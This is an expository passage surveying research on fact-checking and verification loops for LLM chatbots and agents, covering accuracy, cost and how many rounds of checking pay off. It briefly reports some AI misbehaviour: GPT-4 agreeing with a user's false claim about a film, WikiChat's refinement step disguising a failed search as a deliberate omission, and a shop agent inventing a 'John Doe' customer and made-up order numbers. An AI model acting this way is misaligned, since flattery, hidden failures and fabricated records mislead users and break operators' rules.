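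Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, described a chatbot that uses the English Wikipedia as its source. It produces each reply in seven steps:

1. **Search.** The model writes a query and notes whether the answer should be recent, from a particular year or from any time. The program retrieves three passages of up to 120 words each.
2. **Filter.** The model extracts the relevant facts as short points and discards the rest.
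3. **Draft.** Without reading those passages, the model also answers from its own knowledge.
4. **Split.** The model rewrites the draft as separate claims that make sense alone, replacing words such as "he" or "last year".
5. **Check.** The program retrieves two passages for each claim, and the model decides whether they support it, refute it or leave it open. Only supported claims survive.
6. **Rewrite.** The model writes a new reply from the surviving claims and the points from the search.
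7. **Refine.** The model scores this reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct handling of time, then revises it, much as in Self-Refine.

The checking prompt includes an example claim that the last eruption of the volcano Mauna Loa began on 25 March 1984. One retrieved passage confirms that an eruption began that day, but another describes an eruption in November 2022. The right verdict is therefore "refuted", although the first passage could be mistaken for support.

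### Where the accuracy came from

Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user in conversations about 20 popular, 20 obscure and 20 recent topics. The chatbot replied five times in each conversation, and crowd workers compared every claim in the replies with Wikipedia. The table shows results for WikiChat running on GPT-4 and for GPT-4 alone, without search.

| Topics | Accuracy, GPT-4 alone | Accuracy, WikiChat | Draft claims that passed the check | Turns with nothing relevant found |
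|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% | 1.1% |
| Obscure | 56.0% | 94.6% | 55.4% | 19.0% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% | 61.7% | 12.7% |

WikiChat also made more claims per turn than GPT-4 (3.6 compared with 2.5). But Wikipedia was both WikiChat's source and the standard for judging claims, so true claims missing from Wikipedia counted as wrong. This probably lowered GPT-4's score more than WikiChat's.

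In a second test, 40 people each chatted about a recent topic of their choice with one of the two systems. WikiChat's claims were 97.9% accurate and GPT-4's 42.9%. Participants' ratings differed much less, at 3.8 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4 out of 5. Some people who praised GPT-4 had received several false answers without noticing. In one conversation, GPT-4 described the film *Reality* as a thriller about a virtual reality game. When the participant suggested that the main character was a whistleblower, GPT-4 agreed and said she was a whistleblower inside the game.

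WikiChat differs from GPT-4 alone mainly in that it reads retrieved passages and checks its draft. Semnani and colleagues did not test these two steps separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate of each one's effect. On average, the search supplied 4.0 points that a reply could use, and 1.5 of the draft's 2.4 claims passed the check. If 98% of the retrieved points are right and 66% of the draft claims are, as for GPT-4 alone, using all of them without a check would give about 86% accuracy. By this estimate, the search accounts for 20 percentage points of the 31-point gain in accuracy and the check for the other 11.

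Under the same assumptions, WikiChat could have dropped both the draft and the check and still been about 98% accurate, but with 27% less material. The check is useful mainly for letting the chatbot safely include the model's own knowledge. In practice, a reply based only on retrieved passages would probably be less than 98% accurate, because models also add facts that aren't in the passages. Semnani and colleagues cite an evaluation of Bing Chat, an early chatbot with web search, in which the retrieved pages supported only 58.7% of the facts it stated.

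After the refinement step, GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated replies 0.2 points higher for relevance and 0.3 points higher for naturalness on a five-point scale. The share of replies that handled time correctly rose by 2.3 percentage points overall and by 6 points on recent topics. The naturalness gain is the least certain, because GPT-4's naturalness ratings agreed only weakly with those of one of the two researchers who rated a sample. None of the four refinement criteria covers factual accuracy.

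### The price of checking

WikiChat cost 19.6 cents per claim and took 26.6 seconds per turn, compared with 0.7 cents and 5.8 seconds for GPT-4 alone. It also made more claims per turn, so each turn cost about 70 cents, compared with 2 cents for GPT-4. WikiChat made roughly ten model calls per turn, and most of the prompts contained several worked examples, which lengthened the input. Searching Wikipedia took only about 0.2 seconds. Five participants complained about the delay.

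GPT-4 alone made about 0.85 false claims per turn and WikiChat about 0.10, at a cost of roughly 90 cents for each one avoided. WikiChat avoided 1.1 false claims per turn on recent topics but only 0.09 on popular ones, where GPT-4 was already accurate. If the program could tell in advance which questions need checking, a developer could save most of the money spent checking replies on popular topics and lose little accuracy.

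### Moving the checks into training

Semnani and colleagues reduced the cost by training a small model to perform all the steps. They had WikiChat discuss 750 topics with a simulated user, recorded GPT-4's input and output at each step, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 37,500 of these records. The trained model doesn't need worked examples in its prompts. It also gives its verdicts without written reasoning and combines the last two steps, which did not measurably lower quality.

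The small version is faster than the GPT-4 version, taking 7.6 seconds per turn, and runs on a single graphics processor. Its accuracy is 91.1%, compared with 40.9% for the same LLaMA model without the pipeline. But 8.9% of its claims are wrong, more than three times the GPT-4 version's 2.7%. On popular topics, the small version is about as accurate as GPT-4 alone.

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) uses the checks only to train the model that writes the reply. One model plays three roles. The solver replies to a question using supplied documents. The proposer splits the reply into small questions, each paired with its answer from the reply. The checker answers those questions from the documents without seeing the reply. This is the principle behind Chain-of-Verification, except that the checker has documents to consult.

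The training reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the solver's claims, and −1 if any differs. If each claim in a reply had an independent 95% chance of matching, a reply with ten claims would avoid the penalty only 60% of the time. A gentler reward, based on the share of wrong claims, averaged 55.5% across seven tests, compared with 61.3% for the strict one. The method needs no answer key, but the checker can also be wrong, so the program uses the most common of several checker answers to each question.

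Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 55.2% to 75.2% on tests of whether summaries, answers and other texts agree with supplied documents. On another such test, FACTS Grounding, the best version's score rose from 57.1% to 85.2%. Most of the improvement came from training the solver. Training the checker as well added 2 to 5 points on average across the seven tests.

These gains are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks. On turning data into text, what seems to be the same configuration also scores 72.7% in one comparison and 58.7% in another. The training concentrated on numbers, and none of the tests was a conversation. A shop's agent might learn to copy prices correctly and still overlook a date change made 28 turns earlier.

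MARCH adds no calls per turn because the trained model needs no separate checker when it replies. All the extra computation takes place in training, where each example requires an answer, a list of questions and several rounds of checking. The method therefore suits agents that handle many conversations. A developer who can't retrain the model still has to run checks as they are needed.

### Choosing what to check

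*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to use only the checks a reply needs. One refiner looks at facts, a second at the user's interests, and a third at how well the reply fits the conversation. A planner reads the question and the draft, then chooses which refiners to use and in what order. Each chosen refiner reviews and rewrites the previous version.

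Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 100 conversations about places, in which a good reply has to use a particular fact and suit the user. A model judge scored how accurately each reply used the fact, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Use of the fact | Model calls per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| All three refiners in a fixed order | 0.56 to 0.60 | 4.0 |
| All three at once, then a merging step | 0.59 | 5.0 |
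| Refiners chosen by the planner | 0.65 | 4.4 |

The planner improved the replies but did not save calls, because it used about 2.4 of the three refiners on average and needed a call of its own. Eight human raters also preferred this system's replies, scoring their use of facts at 0.79, compared with 0.57 for unrefined drafts and 0.36 for drafts revised with Self-Refine.

The fact refiner had no source to consult, since its prompt contained only the user's question, the topic and the drafts. About half of the gain from 0.49 to 0.65 came from running the refiner on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the drafts. With Claude 3 Sonnet in every role, the score was 0.57, slightly below the 0.58 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with a single unrefined draft. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled every role, refinement raised its score from 0.58 to 0.78.

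Choosing the checks before the final text exists is also risky. In one example, a user asked "What is this?" and the first draft asked for more details. The planner found no facts to verify in this draft, so it left out the fact refiner. The other two refiners then identified the building as the Galusha House in Vermont and added the unchecked claim that it had ties to the Underground Railroad. Checking facts after all other revisions can avoid this problem.

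In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model decides separately for each claim whether to search. If it is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes a search query, and after each search it decides again, until it reaches a limit and has to give a verdict. The table compares this method with SAFE, an earlier system that runs a fixed number of searches per claim. Both used GPT-4o-mini to check 559 claims from three datasets, none of which tests dialogue.

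| | SAFE | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Price of model calls and searches | $3.36 | $0.34 |
| Time | 4.25 hours | 1.25 hours |
| False claims caught, FacTool-QA | 79% | 59% |
| False claims caught, FELM-WK | 44% | 44% |
| False claims caught, BingCheck | 69% | 67% |
| True claims rejected, across the datasets | 18 to 24% | 9 to 18% |

Stopping the search early cut the price by 90% and reduced false rejections, but on FacTool-QA it almost doubled the share of false claims that passed, from 21% to 41%. FIRE works best when the model's confidence matches its knowledge. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became more confident when it wrote out its reasoning, and then judged most BingCheck claims without any search. On a fourth dataset, requiring at least one search raised the share of false claims caught from 74% to 78%, but lowered the share of true claims accepted from 84% to 81% and nearly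 doubled the search cost. A shop could let its agent rely on memory for facts such as whether oak is a hardwood, but should require a search for every price and date.

### Keeping the search history

An agent can also save work by remembering what it has already looked up. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (Ravula, Kowtha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on questions about company records. The study compared a main agent that ran its own searches with two designs that gave the searching to a helper agent. One design started a new helper for each task and had it write up its findings. The other kept the same helper throughout the conversation and passed its search results directly to the main agent.

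The table shows the results for 69 questions in three conversations, where later questions could depend on earlier ones.

| Who searches | Right answers | Seconds per question | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 91.3% | 58.3 | 38.7 cents |
| New helper for each task | 91.3% | 79.6 | 13.3 cents |
| Same helper throughout | 89.9% | 54.3 | 12.1 cents |

Accuracy differed by one question. Across all five multi-turn tests, keeping the same helper cost 45% less than having the main agent search. Keeping the helper was 15.6 seconds faster per question than starting a new one, but cost 29% more because its growing history made later calls longer.

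Passing the helper's original search results to the main agent contributed more to the improvement than remembering earlier searches did. When Ravula and colleagues removed only the helper's memory, each question took 4.3 seconds longer and cost 8% more. When they kept the memory but had the helper write up its findings, each question took 17.7 seconds longer and cost 42% more. The original results also give the main agent a better basis for checking its reply, because a write-up can leave out details.

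### Checking replies against the conversation

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to check facts that Wikipedia and company records can't establish, such as what a customer agreed to earlier in the conversation. A model reads each message and labels what it does, such as reporting an observation, proposing an explanation, supporting or undermining a claim, or revising it. A program then updates a map of every claim, the earlier claims it depends on, and whether it still stands.

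To check a reply, the program finds the record that matches the reply's claim and follows its links back through everything it depends on. The reply passes only if all these records, including the first, contain claims that still stand. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no model call. Like the rule-based checker in the cooperative puzzle, the program applies fixed rules and does not judge the wording.

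Suppose the furniture shop's agent has booked a fitter for 14 March because the sofa was due that day. When the customer moves the delivery to 21 March, the program marks the old delivery date as no longer valid. A later reply that the fitter is coming on 14 March fails the check because the booking depends on the old date, even though nobody has mentioned the fitter since the booking was made. A search for messages about the fitter would return only the booking, which looks valid.

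The main experiments tested whether the map helps models answer questions, not how many bad replies the check catches. One benchmark uses a stream of numbered facts, more than a third of which are replaced by later ones, and tests whether models can give the current values. GPT-4o answered 95% of simple questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 98% with the map. When the answer required several linked facts, its accuracy rose from 13% to 74%. The small Qwen2.5 7B improved much more on simple questions, from 46% to 98%.

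Results were weaker on BEAM, whose long conversations are more like real ones. The map helped mainly when a relevant statement had changed during the conversation, and even then most answers earned little credit. The average score in those cases was 0.249 out of 1 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When nothing relevant had changed, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353, and the difference was not significant for any of the five models.

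The program's logic is exact, but the map can be wrong because a model writes it. On fact streams and logic puzzles, GPT-4o built the map almost perfectly from plain text. In an invented conversation between three engineers, it labelled at most 52% of the messages exactly right. It got only 50% right among the messages where an explanation gained or lost support, which the check depends on most. The reply must also be matched to the right record before the check, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that step.

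Building the map takes far more tokens than using it. GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to interpret a stream of about 6,000 tokens. Each question then took 97 to 174 tokens, compared with 753 to 811 for retrieval. He and colleagues report that the method saves tokens relative to full context after about 16 questions. At these rates, it would take about 150 questions to save tokens relative to retrieval. On BEAM it would never do so, because each question took more tokens with the map (3,700) than with retrieval (3,300). A shop would therefore use such a map to avoid acting on cancelled arrangements rather than to save money.

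### How grounded checks fail

The source may not contain the answer. WikiChat found nothing relevant in 12.7% of turns, and six participants complained that it had not answered some of their questions directly. Semnani and colleagues confirmed that Wikipedia lacked the information those participants wanted. A chatbot should admit when it has not found an answer, but WikiChat's refinement step can hide that admission. When a user asked about ethical dilemmas in the film *M3GAN*, the search found nothing. The refinement step changed "Sorry, I'm not sure" into a reply that the film does raise ethical questions but that giving details would spoil the plot, as if the search had found those details.

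The search can also miss supporting evidence, which leads the check to reject true claims. WikiChat's drafting step uses the same prompt as GPT-4 alone, and 94.9% of GPT-4's claims about popular topics were correct. The check passed only 80.1% of WikiChat's draft claims on those topics. If the drafts were as accurate as GPT-4's replies, the check rejected at least about one true claim in six, probably because the two short passages retrieved per claim often left out the supporting sentence. WikiChat could still reply with other facts from its first search, but an agent that checks a single delivery date has no other fact to use if the check wrongly rejects it.

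A check can also accept irrelevant or wrong text as support. In Ravula and colleagues' design, the helper signals that the search is complete before it receives the results. Irrelevant records can then reach the main agent, which has to detect the problem and request another search. It did so on 11 of 279 questions, and about 20 of its final answers were wrong, some perhaps because of irrelevant records. Sources can also contain errors. A page that Xie and colleagues retrieved gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct number was 427.

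Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's mistakes. In 30 cases, the model searched too little or found insufficient or inaccurate evidence. In 16, it relied on false information from its training. In 26, it reasoned badly, for example by rejecting a claim because the evidence named a game "Word-Cross Puzzle" instead of "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle". Another 44 came from faults in the datasets, such as wrong labels or text that made no claim. The rest concerned debatable questions or specialist science. More searching would therefore fix only some of these errors, and FIRE's true error rate is lower than its scores suggest.

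With the stronger GPT-4o, FIRE accepted 29% of the false claims in FacTool-QA and rejected 12% of the true ones, close to the 30% and 10% in the worked example of repeated checking. If one claim in five were false, 7.6% of the claims accepted after a single check would be false. On FELM-WK, FIRE accepted 46% of the false claims and rejected 14% of the true ones. With the same share of false claims to begin with, 11.8% of those it accepted would still be false.

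### Models that search for themselves

WikiChat's largest gains were on recent topics, which GPT-4 hadn't been trained on and couldn't look up. A current agent can search before it writes, which removes much of that advantage. When Ravula and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run its own searches, it answered 87.5% to 96.5% of questions correctly in the multi-turn tests, without a separate fact-checker. The questions were about company records, so the scores aren't directly comparable with WikiChat's.

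A model can have the right text and still use it incorrectly. In leaderboard results that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium setting was given the documents it needed, and its output agreed with them in 88% of answers to questions, 77% of summaries and 67% of texts written from data. Yuan and colleagues found the same weakness in their memory tests. Grounded checks could catch many of these errors because the evidence is already available.

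A fair test today would compare an agent that searches with the same agent plus a check of each claim. WikiChat's figures can't replace this test, because checking helps less when the draft has fewer false claims. Suppose a check rejects 71% of false claims and 12% of true ones. It would remove three false claims for every true one from the answers of GPT-4 without search, where 34% of claims are wrong. If a searching agent got only 7% of its claims wrong, the same check would remove more than two true claims for every false one.

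The searching agent's error rate would still fall, from 7% to 2.4% of the claims it kept. Whether that justifies the lost claims depends on what the program does after a rejection. If it deletes the claim, as WikiChat does, the customer often loses correct information. If it searches again, the agent can recover many of the true claims, and a false rejection mainly adds an extra search and a longer wait.

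## Measurements of accuracy and cost as the number of checks grows

An agent that searches again after every rejection may go through several rounds before it replies, so a developer needs to know when further rounds stop being worthwhile. Researchers have measured this mainly in mathematics, planning and programming, where a program can grade every answer. Of the measurements below, only the customer-service tests come from dialogue.

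### Rounds that spoil more answers than they repair

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, from February 2026, tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on competition mathematics, arithmetic word problems, graduate-level science and everyday knowledge. Each model writes its reasoning one step at a time, then judges its answer. If it rejects the answer, it names the first wrong step and resumes from the step before it.

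The models could repair their reasoning when a perfect check decided which answers to send back, and the method then achieved gains of 20 to 40%. When the models judged their own answers, their verdicts were mostly 60 to 80% accurate overall in every round. In later rounds, however, they caught more of their wrong answers but recognised far fewer of their right ones.

Part of this decline may come from which questions reach the later rounds rather than from worse judgement. Suppose a model recognises a right answer 95% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. In the first round it recognises 67.5% of right answers. It sends back mostly questions from the difficult half, so if it answers them correctly again, it recognises only 44% of those answers in the second round.

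The researchers also tried nine checks per round, with different rules for combining the verdicts:

| When the program sends an answer back | Wrong answers caught | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check rejects it | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks reject it | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
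| All nine checks reject it | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

By the break-even rule for repeated checking, a single check per round would help only a model that gets more than 64% of questions wrong. The other rules are no better, with thresholds between 63% and 73%. (The paper defines the last two columns as shares of the initially right and initially wrong answers. If they are shares of all answers, as another of its tables implies, a single check per round simply costs 4.7 points.)

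Taking the majority of nine checks hardly improved on a single check. If the nine had made independent mistakes, the majority would have caught about 88% of wrong answers and left about 86% of right ones alone. Both measured figures were 70%, which suggests that a model repeats most of its misjudgements when asked again.

The way the loop ended was a good predictor of whether the revision had helped. When the model accepted an answer, it had repaired 6.4% of answers and spoiled 2.5%. When it rejected an answer but then could not find a wrong step, it had repaired 2.0% and spoiled 51.3%. When it ran out of rounds, it had repaired 5.4% and spoiled 77.4%. The researchers therefore had the program return to the first answer unless the model accepted a later one. With this change, the method repaired more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round, and it beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification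 on every model except the smallest Llama.

### Ten rounds that kept helping

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from unaided checks on planning puzzles. The model had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time (Blocksworld), deliver packages by truck and plane (Logistics), and guide a robot through rooms using keys (Mini-Grid). Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, checked it and, if it found a mistake, wrote another with its failed plans and critiques in its context. It stopped when it accepted a plan or after ten rounds of revision.

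The table shows the percentage of plans that reached the goal, according to a separate program. In the last column, that program also did the checking.

| Puzzle | First plan | Model checks itself | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
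| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Much of the gain came in the first round, but accuracy kept rising in later rounds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained more than 21 points on the smaller Blocksworld puzzles. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B gained a little on Logistics and nothing on Blocksworld.

The main remaining error was false acceptance. An accepted plan is not checked again, so wrongly accepted plans accumulate with each round, even when the check is fairly strict. On 1,000 Blocksworld problems, the model made about 6,300 calls, half of them to write plans, so it checked roughly 3,150 plans. About 800 of these were right, since the check rarely rejected a right plan. The check accepted at most 203 of the other 2,350, or 9%, because only 203 plans were still wrong at the end. If the model keeps writing wrong plans for a problem, up to eleven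 of them are checked, so a 9% risk per plan can leave a fifth of the final plans wrong.

How the model carried out the check mattered more than the number of rounds. The full instructions told it to look up each action's conditions, verify that they held, and write out the resulting state before moving on. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of these instructions:

| Check | Right after the last round | Model calls per problem |
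|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, majority of five checks | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Full instructions, two checks that must both accept | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| Full instructions with worked examples, one check | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Same, without the examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Told only to verify each action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Told only to reason about the plan | 57.5% | 3.4 |

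The first plans were right in 55 to 57% of cases, so the weakest check barely improved accuracy. It also used the fewest calls, because it accepted wrong plans quickly. A developer who looked only at the number of calls might think this check was efficient.

Extra checks within a round helped here, unlike in the February study, but they took many calls for each additional correct plan. Going from one check to five produced 49 more correct plans per thousand problems and took 7,700 more calls, or about 157 calls per additional plan. The first check produced one additional correct plan for every 23 extra calls.

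### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most in how often the model rejected its own correct answers. In the planning study it very rarely did, so further rounds could fix wrong plans with little risk to correct ones. In the February study, the model rejected a third of its correct answers in a single check and could then change them to wrong ones.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this. The prompt for a planning puzzle contains every rule that decides whether a plan works, and the model can check one action at a time against those rules. The check is therefore mechanical, as it was in the formula puzzles on which newer models corrected themselves well. Questions about science or everyday knowledge seldom come with such rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro was probably also a better judge than most of the open models. Separating these causes would require a study that ran both procedures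 on the same model and questions.

The furniture shop's agent makes both kinds of check. It can test a proposed refund against written conditions one at a time, such as whether the sofa is unused and whether the customer is within the 30-day limit, so several rounds of checking might be worthwhile. But if it recalled a delivery date from the wrong message, it could accept the same mistake in each of ten rounds.

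### Three rounds with recent models

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (November 2026) measured accuracy over up to three rounds on 170 mathematics problems per model. Its own method, AGPV, uses an agent to guide a check of the solution's steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Method | First answer | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
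| DeepSeek Flash | Self-Refine | 52.9 | 58.2 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek Flash | AGPV | 52.9 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek Pro | Self-Refine | 38.8 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek Pro | AGPV | 38.8 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 35B | Self-Refine | 53.5 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 35B | AGPV | 53.5 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT Luna | Self-Refine | 23.5 | 28.8 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

No model lost accuracy in any round, unlike the older models that Huang and colleagues tested on school mathematics in 2023. But the problems here were hard for the models tested, which favours revision. With AGPV, most of the gain came in the first round. DeepSeek Flash's gains from Self-Refine roughly halved each round (5.3, 2.4 and 1.2 points), as the recurrence for repeated rewriting predicts. If that continued, its accuracy would level off at about 63%. DeepSeek Pro's gains did not shrink, but one point is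 less than two problems, so the pattern could be chance.

AGPV's advantage also depends on the token budget. When each problem could use 40,000 additional tokens, Self-Refine was the most accurate of the three methods compared. AGPV overtook it at about 61,000 tokens. Raising the limit from 90,000 to 700,000 tokens then lifted AGPV's accuracy from 65.9% to 74.1%. Using hundreds of thousands of tokens may be acceptable for an important mathematics problem, but few shops would allow an agent that many to check a reply about a product.

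### A check at every step with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory of checking costs on GPT-6 Astra. They linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, so that each problem needed an earlier answer, and ran 70 chains in several ways. In some runs, the model attempted a whole chain in one call. In others, it worked step by step, reading either the full history or only the earlier answer it needed. In the last arrangement, the model also accepted or rejected each step.

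| Method | Chains with the right final answer | Chains with every step right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| Step by step, full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| Step by step, needed answer only, with a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The checked version was the most accurate and read less than a tenth as much as the version with the full history. Caching would narrow that gap; on the practice chains, it reduced the ratio from 11 to about 3. The program could also identify exactly which earlier answer each problem needed, whereas an agent in conversation has to search for it and may miss it.

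The accuracy differences are small. Because the checked version made no mistakes, a paired test can be calculated from the counts. It gives p = 0.06 for final answers compared with the single call and p = 0.25 compared with the full history. The three versions also differ in what the model read, so checking may explain only part of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra made few errors to begin with, since a success rate of 64 in 70 over 16 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.6% per step, so a check had little to correct.

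A separate test used harder arithmetic, in which each step multiplies a long number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 16 digits. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains of 16 steps ended correctly. Zhao and colleagues set a target of 90% and fixed their rule for choosing a policy before running new chains. Using this rule, they chose to check every four steps and redo those four steps if the check found an error. This policy failed on 1 chain in 100. Of the policies that met the target, it required the least work, equivalent to 25.2 solving calls per chain, exactly as forecast.

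Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary program as the check in this test and assigned it the measured price of GPT-6 Astra's own yes-or-no check. The program calculated the right result for each stretch, so it never made a mistake. The experiment therefore supports the formula for how often to check when the checks are always correct.

The forecasts also held when the researchers changed how much compute a check used. When a check used as much compute as 1, 4 or 16 solving calls, the tested intervals that used the least compute overall were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as predicted. One assumption failed because some numbers caused far more errors than others. A developer who relies on an average error rate may therefore miss a few steps that need checking every time.

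### More checks or more answers

Instead of checking an answer, a developer could use the same tokens to generate another one. Majority voting uses extra answers in this way, and it outperformed debate in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared the two uses of tokens on 150 problems from each of two mathematics tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens generated, including critiques, and calculated the accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens. Self-Refine used three rounds of critique and revision, which took five to six times as many tokens as a single answer.

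In another comparison, the model wrote eight answers and then chose one as the best. Mirzaei also took the most common of the same eight answers, so the two methods differed only in the last step. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model and test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost | Model picks from eight | Count of the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
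| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Three rounds of Self-Refine did not change accuracy in five of the six settings and lowered it in the sixth. Across all the methods tested, none did significantly better than voting in any of 36 comparisons, and ten comparisons showed significantly worse results. Only two of those ten remain significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, but methods in which a model judged or rewrote its own work did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

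Model size changed one of these results. Letting the model pick from eight answers lowered accuracy by up to 17 points with the smaller models, and the 1.5B model chose the first answer about three quarters of the time. With the 7B model, the loss was one or two points and could be due to chance. Rewriting still did worse than voting at that size. Mirzaei also cites a study in which a model trained as a checker beat voting at about 7 billion parameters, so training may make a check worth the tokens it uses.

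These models are old and far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and the recent DeepSeek models did gain from Self-Refine. But voting was not among the three methods in that token-matched comparison, so the gains don't show that refinement was the best use of the tokens.

Checking uses far less computation than voting if the check is reliable enough. In a small additional test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra answered each arithmetic step 15 times and a program took the most common result. This solved all six chains but used 240 solving calls per chain, nearly ten times the computation of checking every four steps with a perfect checking program.

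Voting is also hard to apply to conversation. A program can count how many drafts give the answer "42", but two good replies to a customer rarely use the same words. The program could instead extract one fact from each draft, such as the delivery date, and choose the most common value. But if all the drafts took the same mistake from the retrieved turns, the vote would only confirm it, as repeated checks would.

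### The overhead in customer-service conversations

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of checking in simulated conversations with customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent looks up records, changes bookings or orders, and must follow rules such as confirming the customer's identity. A conversation succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The agents ran on two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

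The basic agent makes one call per turn and acts immediately. In the checked version, the model plans, proposes an action, and then judges the proposal against the company's rules. If it rejects the proposal, it can revise the action, with up to three attempts per turn. The program then carries out the last proposal, even if the model rejected it. The table shows averages per conversation for both versions.

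| Model and setting | Model calls | Tokens | Tokens exceeded in 5% of checked conversations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 → 25.0 | 32,500 → 90,100 | 169,000 | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 13.1 → 26.3 | 32,100 → 83,300 | 136,000 | 21.2% → 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 → 29.7 | 58,300 → 128,700 | 335,000 | 28.7% → 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 18.4 → 29.7 | 52,900 → 107,700 | 298,000 | 4.9% → 5.5% |

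When the comparison includes another version, whose check did not have the company's rules, calls rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. With that version, the 5% of GLM-4-9B's airline conversations that used the most tokens used at least 355,000 each, six times the average without checks. Some of the overhead comes from planning, so the total is an upper estimate of what checking alone would add.

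Token use grew faster than the number of calls because each call became longer. GPT-OSS-20B's airline calls averaged 2,800 tokens without checks and 3,600 with them. The model's plans and verdicts were added to the history, and every later call read them again. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens of instructions and each of ten turns adds 250 tokens to the history. With one call per turn, the agent reads 31,250 tokens in total. Checking every turn doubles the number of calls, and if each verdict adds 150 more tokens to the history, the total rises to 76,000, or 2.4 times as many. If the program deleted each verdict after use, the total would only double. Repeated rejections increase the total further because each one adds a new proposal and a new verdict.

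The extra calls barely improved the success rate, which changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points across the two checked versions. More attempts would not have helped either. Over 95% of sequences of rejections were only one rejection long, so the agent usually found something that the check would accept, but this seldom led to the right result. In 28 conversations, the check rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those conversations succeeded.

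Most of the apparent successes also broke the rules. In 93.7% of its shop conversations, GPT-OSS-20B used a customer or order number that did not come from the records or the customer. When one customer declined to identify themselves, the agent invented a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted these details. Sah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a program confirm that every customer or order number the agent uses appeared earlier in the conversation. This would be a grounded check that needs no model call and adds nothing to the history.

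Larger models may recover from rejections more often. Checking the answer to a single question can also add fewer tokens than checking did in these conversations. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), which tested models on local hardware, a second call to review an answer in school mathematics generated 39 tokens on average, because the model mostly confirmed what it had written. The two calls together used 1.4 times as many tokens as a single answer. A pipeline of several agents used close to 30 times as many and was the least accurate method.

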